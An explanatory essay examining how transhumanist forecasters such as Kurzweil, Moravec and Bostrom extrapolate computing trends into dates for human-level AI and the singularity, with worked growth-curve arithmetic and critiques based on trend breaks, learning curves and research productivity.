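# Exponential Trend Extrapolation in Transhumanist Forecasts and the Objection from Discontinuities

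## What transhumanists predict and what the dispute is about

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement that favours using technology to take people past their biological limits. Its members want longer lives and better minds, and many expect these changes to eventually produce "posthumans", whose abilities would far exceed those of anyone now alive. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Today's movement took shape in California in the 1980s.

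A person can want these things without predicting when they will arrive, but the movement's best-known claims include dates. Many of those dates come from trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The data are usually about computing, which has become cheaper at a remarkably steady pace. Forecasters extend that trend to a threshold, the level at which they think a new technology becomes possible, and predict the technology for the year the trend gets there. Critics object that trends can break, and that decades of smooth growth are weak evidence that this one won't.

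### The predictions and their dates

The most frequently quoted dates come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on artificial intelligence for more than sixty years. He set them out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept the main ones in its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will come first, in 2029, a date he has held to since 1999. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he tied it to two achievements. A machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person, and a computer will be able to do basically anything a human can do. The second is much harder than the first, and a forecast that combines them is hard to score. Kurzweil recalls that Stanford University held a conference on the prediction,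 with about a thousand people, and that their average guess was a hundred years. By 2024 he was on the cautious side, citing Elon Musk's expectation of two years and conceding that human-level AI would probably arrive before his own date. Others in the same tradition have had to move their dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level machines by 2010, and ten years later he expected them by 2040.

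Kurzweil expects radical life extension to follow almost at once. The turning point, which he calls "longevity escape velocity", is when medical progress adds a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He told Science Friday that progress currently gives back about four months a year and will give back the full twelve between 2029 and 2035. He added that this doesn't guarantee any individual a long life, since a healthy twenty-year-old can still die in an accident tomorrow. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that the book contains a bolder claim, that the first person who will live to 1,000 may already be alive. At least one earlier forecast of this kind has failed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

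Kurzweil predicts that human brains will merge with computers in the 2030s. According to *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), from the Russian news agency РИА Новости, he expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the cortex to the cloud. He expects this to multiply human intelligence a million times by 2045, a figure that the Romanian agency Mediafax, in *„Profetul” singularității*, takes from his interview with The Guardian. He sees the merger as a continuation of what people already do. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that humans made the machines that use language, so these machines are another way for humans to expand who they are.

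Uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer where it would keep running, has the vaguest predicted date. Kurzweil makes two separate predictions that sound similar. According to Mediafax, he expects software in the late 2020s to build convincing simulations of particular people from their messages, photographs and videos. He calls such a copy "You 2". According to RIA Novosti, he expects consciousness itself to be copied only after the singularity. A convincing simulation would be little evidence that consciousness can be copied, because a program can imitate how someone writes without preserving their mind.

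The last prediction is the singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. Kurzweil predicts it for 2045, and he reaffirmed that date in 2024. These predictions depend on one another. Kurzweil expects AI to find the medicines that bring escape velocity, and he defines the singularity as the merger with the cloud. An error in the 2029 date would therefore affect many of the later predictions.

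### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for instance by growing without limit. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician and friend, recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism without using the word. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word to this mechanism. His list of his essays,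 *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in the magazine Omni as his first published piece on the subject, and the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage, including its comparison to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil took up the term in 2005 and, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity*, added that people would outgrow their own bodies and brains by merging with machines.

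Several heads of technology companies now say the singularity has begun. The founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to investors in August 2026 that the world had entered it on January 1st; Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had made similar announcements earlier in the year, Kahn reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the fullest case. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains a lecture in which he told an International Monetary Fund audience that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He took his definition from Vinge and cited as evidence AI systems that contribute to frontier mathematics, design viruses from scratch and operate laboratory equipment. On the same day, the Australian economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman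 AI to fusion power, as something that is always twenty years away.

This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "singularity" means. Clark offers strong evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up science, but none on whether anyone will connect a cortex to a server. A person can consistently believe that Vinge's singularity began in 2026 and that Kurzweil's will not come in 2045 or at all. Good and Vinge also describe a break after which the old trends no longer apply, while Kurzweil extends much the same exponential curve through the arrival of superhuman machines and beyond. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued as early as 2007 that these ideas conflict and that people should stop treating them as one.

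### Growth curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. The time such a quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and if the quantity starts at *x*₀ and has a doubling time *T*, then after *t* years it stands at

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*).

If a dollar buys one unit of computing today and that amount doubles every two years, it will buy 32 units after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and a little over a million after forty. On a chart with a linear scale, the curve looks almost flat for the first thirty years, because the value at year thirty is only about 3% of the value at year forty. The curve then seems to shoot upward, although the doubling time never changes.

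A logarithmic chart removes this illusion. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log *x* = log *x*₀ + (*t*/*T*) log 2, the equation of a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend in the line means the growth rate has changed. When Kurzweil explains why he got 2029 right and others did not, he has in mind a straight line on a logarithmic graph of price-performance, or computing speed per constant dollar.

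The same arithmetic fits his forecast about ageing, although there is much less data. Rising from four months of life regained each year to twelve is a threefold increase, or about 1.6 doublings. If that takes five to eleven years from 2024, the doubling time is roughly three to seven years.

Two other curves matter to the dispute. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, as a population of bacteria does when it runs out of food. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the formula reaches infinity at the end of year four. Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential curve is finite at every date, and its shape has no special point in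 2045 or any other year. The year stands out only because the forecaster has placed a threshold there.

### Breaks in the trend

A discontinuity, or break, is a departure from the earlier trend too large to be noise, the ordinary scatter of data points around the line. It can be a jump, which is a sudden shift in level, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the new line is parallel to the old one after a jump, and steeper or flatter after a slope change.

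The difference matters a good deal for dates. Take the example above, with its two-year doubling time, and set the threshold at 2²⁰ units, a little over a million. Without a break the series gets there in year 40. Now let something happen in year 10:

| Event in year 10 | Year in which the series reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| No break | 40 |
| Jump up, tenfold | about 33 |
| Jump down, tenfold | about 47 |
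| Doubling time shortens to one year | 25 |
| Doubling time lengthens to four years | 70 |

Even a tenfold jump moves the predicted date by less than seven years, but a change in the doubling time, which might be hard to notice when it happens, moves it by decades. If growth stops altogether below the threshold, there is no date to predict.

Breaks can go upward or downward. The typical upward break is a breakthrough, such as a new method that immediately achieves what the old one would have needed years of improvement to reach. Vinge thought the singularity would begin this way, and that it might surprise even the researchers who caused it while believing they were only adjusting some parameters. Downward breaks have more varied causes, including a physical limit, a war, a legal ban, or the collapse of an economy or of the industry that funds the research. Some of these would only delay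 progress. If a government lifts a ban after ten years and research resumes at its old pace, the new trend line runs parallel to the old one, ten years later.

Vinge considered two of the downward cases himself. If single neurons do far more computing than most people then believed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case he expected performance curves to flatten in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. He took bans less seriously. In his view, every step in automation brings such a great economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it ensures that someone else gets there first. That argument is about incentives, and the hardware curve on which he based his date neither supports nor weakens it.

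### The argument and the objection

Both sides agree that the forecast depends heavily on the exponential trend. Quiggin, a critic of the forecast, identified Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's whole case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The forecasters argue that the price-performance of computing has grown exponentially for more than eighty years, keeping its pace as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. They expect this to continue because technology builds on itself. As Kurzweil observed in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design the next ones. To predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence, the forecasters estimate the computing power it requires and find the year when the extended trend reaches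 that level. They expect such machines to then speed up the research on which their other predictions depend.

Critics reply that past growth was smooth because of conditions that may not last. Events that break trends are rare, so eighty years of data may well include none, and their absence is poor evidence of how likely one is in the next twenty years. A breakthrough could bring the predicted technology decades early, while a physical limit or a war could delay it indefinitely. The critics conclude that extrapolating the trend gives a far more precise date than the data justify.

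## How a growth curve is turned into a date

A forecaster who turns a trend into a date goes through five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that has grown steadily, such as price-performance.
2. Fit a curve to its past values and extend it.
3. Choose a threshold, usually an estimate of how much computing a human brain does.
4. Read off the year in which the curve crosses the threshold.
5. Infer what will happen then, for instance that machines will think as well as people.

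Reading off the year is plain arithmetic. If the quantity stands at *x*₀ today and keeps a doubling time of *T* years, it reaches a threshold *θ* after

*t* = *T* · log₂(*θ*/*x*₀) years.

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The other steps require judgment, and forecasters using much the same data have made very different choices.

### Moravec's retina

Nobody has measured how many calculations a brain performs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, got around this by starting with a small piece of nervous tissue whose job he could already do on a computer. The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, does some processing of its own before it sends anything to the rest of the brain. It looks for edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec worked on robot vision, and he knew that a program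 needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

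This figure is low for brain simulation. It allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without copying each cell.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the close match as support for the estimate. This is weak support because nobody has independently measured that fraction. If it were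 one part in 300, the same match would imply a brain of roughly a billion MIPS.

Moravec plotted the MIPS per $1,000 of about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The figure doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Price matters as much as speed in this forecast. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason why anyone would use one to imitate a person when real people were so much cheaper. He concluded that cheap machines would reach his brain estimate in the 2020s.

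Personal computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS and had to become a million times faster to reach the target, which takes 20 doublings. They would get there in 2017 if speed doubled every 12 months, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. His date therefore fits the pace of the 1980s better than the faster pace he had just observed.

All this gives a date for hardware. To extend the forecast to thinking machines, Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as AI researchers get faster computers. A robot with 1 MIPS could track a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. He attributed AI's disappointing early decades to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and researchers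 bought cheaper and cheaper equipment. This explanation is reasonable, but it is a problem for extrapolations from price-performance, because it means computing became vastly cheaper for thirty years without AI programs getting more of it.

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted the link between computing power and progress in AI. Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They preferred problems where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow the hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that under existing conditions computing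 power determined the pace of progress.

Moravec then sketched a toy model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each reach 100 million MIPS each in year 20. If their funder dismisses all but ten and gives each of them a machine a hundred times as expensive, the ten reach that level in year 14. Concentrating the money gains only about six years, and he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time.

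### How his estimate and his date moved

The 1998 figures were his fourth attempt. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a candid history of the earlier ones:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme | mid-1980s |
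| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

These dates are for a certain kind of hardware, so they need not match the 2010 and 2040 dates he gave elsewhere for human-level machines.

His expected date slipped by about 45 years in a little over two decades. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over the same period, but that accounts for only 6.6 doublings, or 13 years at a doubling time of two years. Most of the slip came from a change in which machine he had in mind. As his hopes of a huge public project faded, he based the date on when ordinary buyers could afford the same power.

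In the last revision, between the mid-1980s and the 1990s, Moravec raised the threshold tenfold and cut the machine's assumed price to a tenth. Together these changes required a hundred times more price-performance, but the date hardly moved because new data showed that costs were falling faster than he had thought. It was partly luck that these two large corrections almost cancelled out, so the stable date does not show that the method was sound.

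Moravec arrived at the higher threshold by changing how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s he had compared numbers of neurons, but in the 1990s he compared volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, replying in the same exchange as Hanson, preferred to count neurons. By his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this count implies that it is too large. He also made a separate estimate by assuming that the cortex has 100 million columns of cells, each linked to 1% of the others, with 100 signals a second on every link and one instruction per signal. That comes to 10 billion MIPS.

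Two methods in one short comment give estimates that differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might be unusually efficient or inefficient tissue, and that his estimate could be too high or too low.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

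Kurzweil (2001) used a similar series in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic chart but found an upward curve. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

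He explained the bend with a small model. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and better computers help people to learn faster:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*.

A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so this version has a constant doubling time. To make it speed up, Kurzweil added spending on computing, *N*, which grows exponentially too, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to *N* times *V*. If *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), then

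d*W*/d*t* = *k*·e^(*c*₄*t*)·*W*, with *k* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃,

and the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ · exp[(*k*/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)].

This is a "double exponential", an exponential curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. It outruns any ordinary exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth it stays finite at every date. (The essay contains a slip in the algebra. The solution that Kurzweil prints simplifies to an exponential of *t*², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

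The curve that he fitted to the machines does have the double exponential form:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. If the formula continues to hold, the doubling time falls to 11 months by 2023 and to 8 months by 2049. Kurzweil therefore assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising, for reasons he drew from a general theory of evolution.

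His threshold came from counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and for the whole human race he multiplied that by ten billion people. Reading the curve at these levels, Kurzweil obtained four dates:

| What the money buys | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power of one human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
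| The computing power of all human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

Kurzweil's figure for one brain is 200 times Moravec's. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys Moravec's 10¹⁴ in about 2017, so this 200-fold difference moves the date by only seven years. Kurzweil defended his predictions on the same grounds, writing that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift them by relatively few years.

From 2000 onward, the series counts a simpler kind of calculation, the kind that a network of artificial neurons performs. Kurzweil assumed that these calculations were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, which he equated with about six years of progress. The switch adds a hundredfold jump to the series where the record ends and the forecast begins, and it depends on an expectation about future hardware.

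### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

Neither of Kurzweil's two famous dates is in the table. To reach 2029, he had to add a forecast for software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected personal computers to match the brain's power by about 2020, good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. The software date depends on a separate extrapolation, since he expected engineers to learn the brain's methods from scans whose resolution was doubling every year. In *celebrating* (2020), a reissue of some older essays, Kurzweil recalls that his first book, from the 1980s, gave a range of 2020 to 2050 for machines that match human intelligence.

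The date of 2045 comes from a different threshold. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. The world would by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all living human brains. He did not consider this profound enough to count as the singularity. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and each year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

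AI Impacts found no reason for choosing a billion. It might be an upper limit by which something disruptive should have happened, but that would not explain why the change should come in the 2040s rather than a decade earlier. The growth rate is also odd, because going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001 has a doubling time of eight to ten months in those years.

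### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also applied exponential growth to something much vaguer than computing speed. He wrote in 2001 that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is easy to check. If the rate is 1 in 2000 and doubles every ten years, then after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/10), and the progress of the whole century is

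∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

This is about a quarter less than Kurzweil claimed. The missing assumption is that the doubling time itself shrinks, and he did say that the acceleration was growing. It would only have to shrink slightly. Fehlinger (2000), in *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a mailing list post, fitted the claim with a continuous growth rate of 7.25% a year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half years, and got 19,420 years.

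That repair doesn't work for Kurzweil's companion claim that the first 25 years would bring a century of progress. A ten-year doubling time gives 67 years of progress, and Fehlinger's curve gives 71. Reaching 100 would require a doubling time of about seven and a half years, but at that pace the full century would contain more than 100,000 years of progress. Counting every decade at the rate it reaches only at its end reproduces both of Kurzweil's figures, giving 20,460 years for the century and exactly 100 for the first 25 years. He may have calculated them this way, which overstates the total.

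A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress. *How Much Progress?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, pointed out that if progress had always doubled every decade, the ten years to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the previous million years. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer. This fits his estimate that the twentieth century amounted to 20 to 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, since a constant ten-year doubling time gives only 14. But neither side can check the other's figures without a unit.

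TCS Daily (2005) proposed a forecast that can be checked. If innovation drives productivity and doubles in speed every decade, then productivity growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 should rise to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Fehlinger applied the curve to the past. On that curve, the years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate, yet the household robots that a 1956 novel had depicted in about 1970 still did not exist.

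### Bostrom's supercomputers

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives a range for the brain's computing power, where Moravec and Kurzweil had each used one number. The low end is Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. The high end, roughly 10¹⁷, assumes that a machine would have to simulate every neuron separately, with 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses on each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal.

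Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. At a doubling time of 12 or 18 months, he expected such machines to reach the lower threshold between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. His dates for the lower threshold are about twenty years earlier than Moravec's, although both men used the same estimate of the brain, entirely because Moravec was predicting when an ordinary buyer could afford the power rather than when anyone would have it. Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers got access to such machines. For the software, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would need about 15 years.

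Bostrom was also more careful about how far to extend a trend. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, or past 2012. He wrote that computers might well keep improving after that, but the law would no longer be a reason to expect it. Both dates for his upper threshold fall after 2012, so by his own standard they needed support from studies of what was physically possible.

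Bostrom later added four postscripts. In 2000 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second in about 2005. The record in October 2005 was 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about two doublings short of that, but it had passed his lower threshold within the years he had forecast. He saw no sign of a dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail implied that a whole brain would take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his upper threshold. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that he put the probability of it arriving by 2033 at less than 50%.

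### How far an error moves the date

Forecasters are right that a mistake in the threshold does limited damage. A tenfold error costs log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, however far away the threshold is. What that means in years depends on the doubling time:

| Error in the threshold | Doublings | Doubling time of 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
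| Hundredfold | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| Thousandfold | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |

Bostrom used this reasoning when he noted that a tenfold increase in his upper estimate would add three to five years. The uncertainty about the brain is so large, though, that it can still shift the date considerably. The detailed simulation's 2 × 10¹⁹ is 200,000 times Moravec's 10¹⁴, a difference of 17.6 doublings. These would take nearly 18 years at a doubling time of one year and 35 years at two. If growth slows, any disagreement about the brain shifts the date by more years.

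Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, matter more the further ahead the forecast looks. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the forecaster believes, the wait is also 20% longer, so a threshold that seemed ten years away is twelve years away, and one that seemed forty years away is forty-eight. The error in the computing power predicted for a given year grows much faster. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of one year and the true figure is 1.2 years, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 3 after ten years and about 100 after forty.

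Kurzweil's curve is especially exposed to this, since he extrapolated a growth rate that keeps rising. Starting from the value that his formula gives for 2000, the dates under three assumptions are:

| Doubling time after 2000 | One human brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Stays at its 2000 value of 1.2 years | 2028 | 2068 |
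| Returns to 2 years, as in the 1950s | 2046 | 2112 |

The twentieth-century data fit Kurzweil's formula well, but they cannot show whether the doubling time will keep shrinking after the last machine in the series. If it stops shrinking in 2000 and computing keeps improving at the fastest pace recorded by then, the nearer date comes five years later and the farther one nineteen years later. With a doubling time of two years, which was normal for much of the computer age, the farther date falls in the next century.

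## Why growth might stay exponential, and why it might level off

Several curves fit the past data on computing about equally well, but their predictions differ by decades, so a forecaster needs a reason to prefer one. There are four usual reasons to expect steady exponential growth, each of which depends on conditions that could fail: technology helps to improve itself, producers learn as they produce, firms keep hiring more researchers, and an industry can plan its own progress.

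### Feedback and new paradigms

The simplest version of Kurzweil's feedback model, in which better computers help people to build better ones, gives exponential growth only because it makes knowledge grow at a rate exactly proportional to the computing power available. A more general version is

d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*^*p*,

where *x* is the level of the technology and *p* measures how strongly that level affects its own growth. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is lower but still positive, the technology goes on improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *p* = ½, for instance, *x* eventually grows as the square of time. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

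All of these are cases of positive feedback, so the fact that computers help people design computers does not determine the shape of the curve. The main evidence that *p* is close to 1 is the exponential record itself, which the feedback was meant to explain.

Kurzweil also argues that technologies replace one another in time to keep growth exponential. He uses "paradigm" for a method of making progress, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and he accepts that every paradigm eventually exhausts its potential. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep growing exponentially without it.

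A series of S-curves can add up to something close to an exponential, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the forecast fails because transistors cannot shrink forever. But this happens only if each new ceiling is higher than the last by roughly the same factor and each new method arrives on schedule. If every paradigm adds a fixed amount instead, the total grows linearly, and if one arrives late, there is a plateau. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also adds S-curves together, and predicts that the present wave of AI will fade without a fundamental innovation. Five paradigms give only four transitions, which is not much evidence that a fifth transition will go equally well.

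Whether growth is leveling off now is disputed. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025), an industry analyst who had championed the law for more than forty years, pronounced it dead because the cost of a given area of finished silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If so, each transistor is getting more expensive. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, writes that shrinking is close to its physical limits but considers fears for the power of computing systems premature. Kurzweil's theory can survive the end of shrinking only if computing power keeps growing by other means.

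### Wright's law

Another explanation comes from aircraft manufacturing, where the engineer Theodore Wright found in the 1930s that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour needed per aircraft by the same fraction. The same pattern has appeared in many other fields. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that engineers planning the training of a large language model use Wright's curve with tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from, instead of aircraft.

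If *Z* is cumulative production and *C* the cost of a unit, Wright's law is

*C* = *C*₁·*Z*^(−*w*).

Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−*w*) = 0.8 and *w* is about 0.32.

The paper on learning curves also explains why progress slows with repetition. A learner repeatedly meets situations drawn from some set. If all the situations are about equally common, errors decline exponentially with repetition. If many are rare, the learner masters the common ones early but takes a long time to meet the rest, so errors follow a power law like Wright's.

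There is no date anywhere in Wright's law. To get from production to time, forecasters need a result that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit to Sahal, who published it in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *Z* = *Z*₀·e^(*gt*). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

*C* = *C*₁·*Z*₀^(−*w*) · e^(−*wgt*),

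an exponential fall in cost at the rate *wg*. With the 20% figure and production that doubles every two years, the cost halves about every 6.2 years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied. That makes it very hard to tell from past prices whether costs fall because of production or simply with time.

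The two explanations lead to different predictions once the market stops growing. In the example, total production to date always equals about 2.9 years of output at the current rate. If annual output then stays constant, the next three doublings of the total take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%, but the cuts come less and less often. The decline in cost would slow even without a physical limit, because customers had stopped buying more each year.

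It is also hard to show that production causes the fall in cost, because products sell better when they are cheaper. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem of reverse causality and mention studies of technologies that improved a good deal with little growth in production experience. The Second World War provides an unusually clean test because the US government ordered weapons to fight the war, whatever they cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that production experience and technical progress from elsewhere both lowered unit costs, by roughly similar amounts. If computing works the same way, a collapse in demand would slow its progress considerably but not stop it.

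Where production happens seems to matter less. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that countries learn substantially from one another's installations of renewable energy. A slump or ban in one country should therefore disrupt a trend less than a worldwide one would.

### More researchers for every doubling

Economists have a simpler explanation for Moore's law, which is that the industry spent more and more on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

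growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor density kept doubling every two years, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The fall is a factor of 8 on the narrowest measure of the whole industry's research, 26 on a broad one, and about 350 when counting only Intel and its rival AMD.

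On this account, keeping the line straight on the logarithmic chart has taken a growing research effort, which the chart does not show. That effort could grow quickly because the industry was small in 1971. If research has to grow by 6.8% a year in an economy that grows by 3%, its share of the economy doubles about every 18 years, which cannot continue indefinitely.

The finding has drawn two sorts of criticism, one of which concerns the meaning of "idea". Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises density by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly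 objects that with chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, it is unsurprising that doubling their density again takes many more people.

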